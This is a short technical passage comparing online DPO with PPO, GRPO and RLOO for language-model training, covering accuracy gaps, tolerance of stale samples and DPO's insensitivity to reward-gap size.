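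The two approaches may not be equally accurate on every task. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh cite earlier work in which online DPO closed much but not all of the gap to PPO. The closest comparison of DPO with GRPO used one 8-billion-parameter starting model, and its chat results depended on the benchmark.

DPO may tolerate old samples better than GRPO does. DPO lost no accuracy on mathematics when the model generating the samples was up to 100 steps behind, while plain GRPO lost accuracy with samples up to 64 steps old. But these results come from separate studies with different models, and Lanchantin and colleagues did not run GRPO on old samples. Changes to the reference model and to clipping also removed GRPO's drop in accuracy, so the weakness is not inherent to group advantages.

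DPO does not account for the size of the reward gap, even when both methods are trained on the same completions. This matters little when every pair has one right answer and one wrong one. Results on the genomic task suggest that it can matter when many pairs differ only by a small bonus, but a fair test would give online DPO and RLOO the same graded reward and the same samples.
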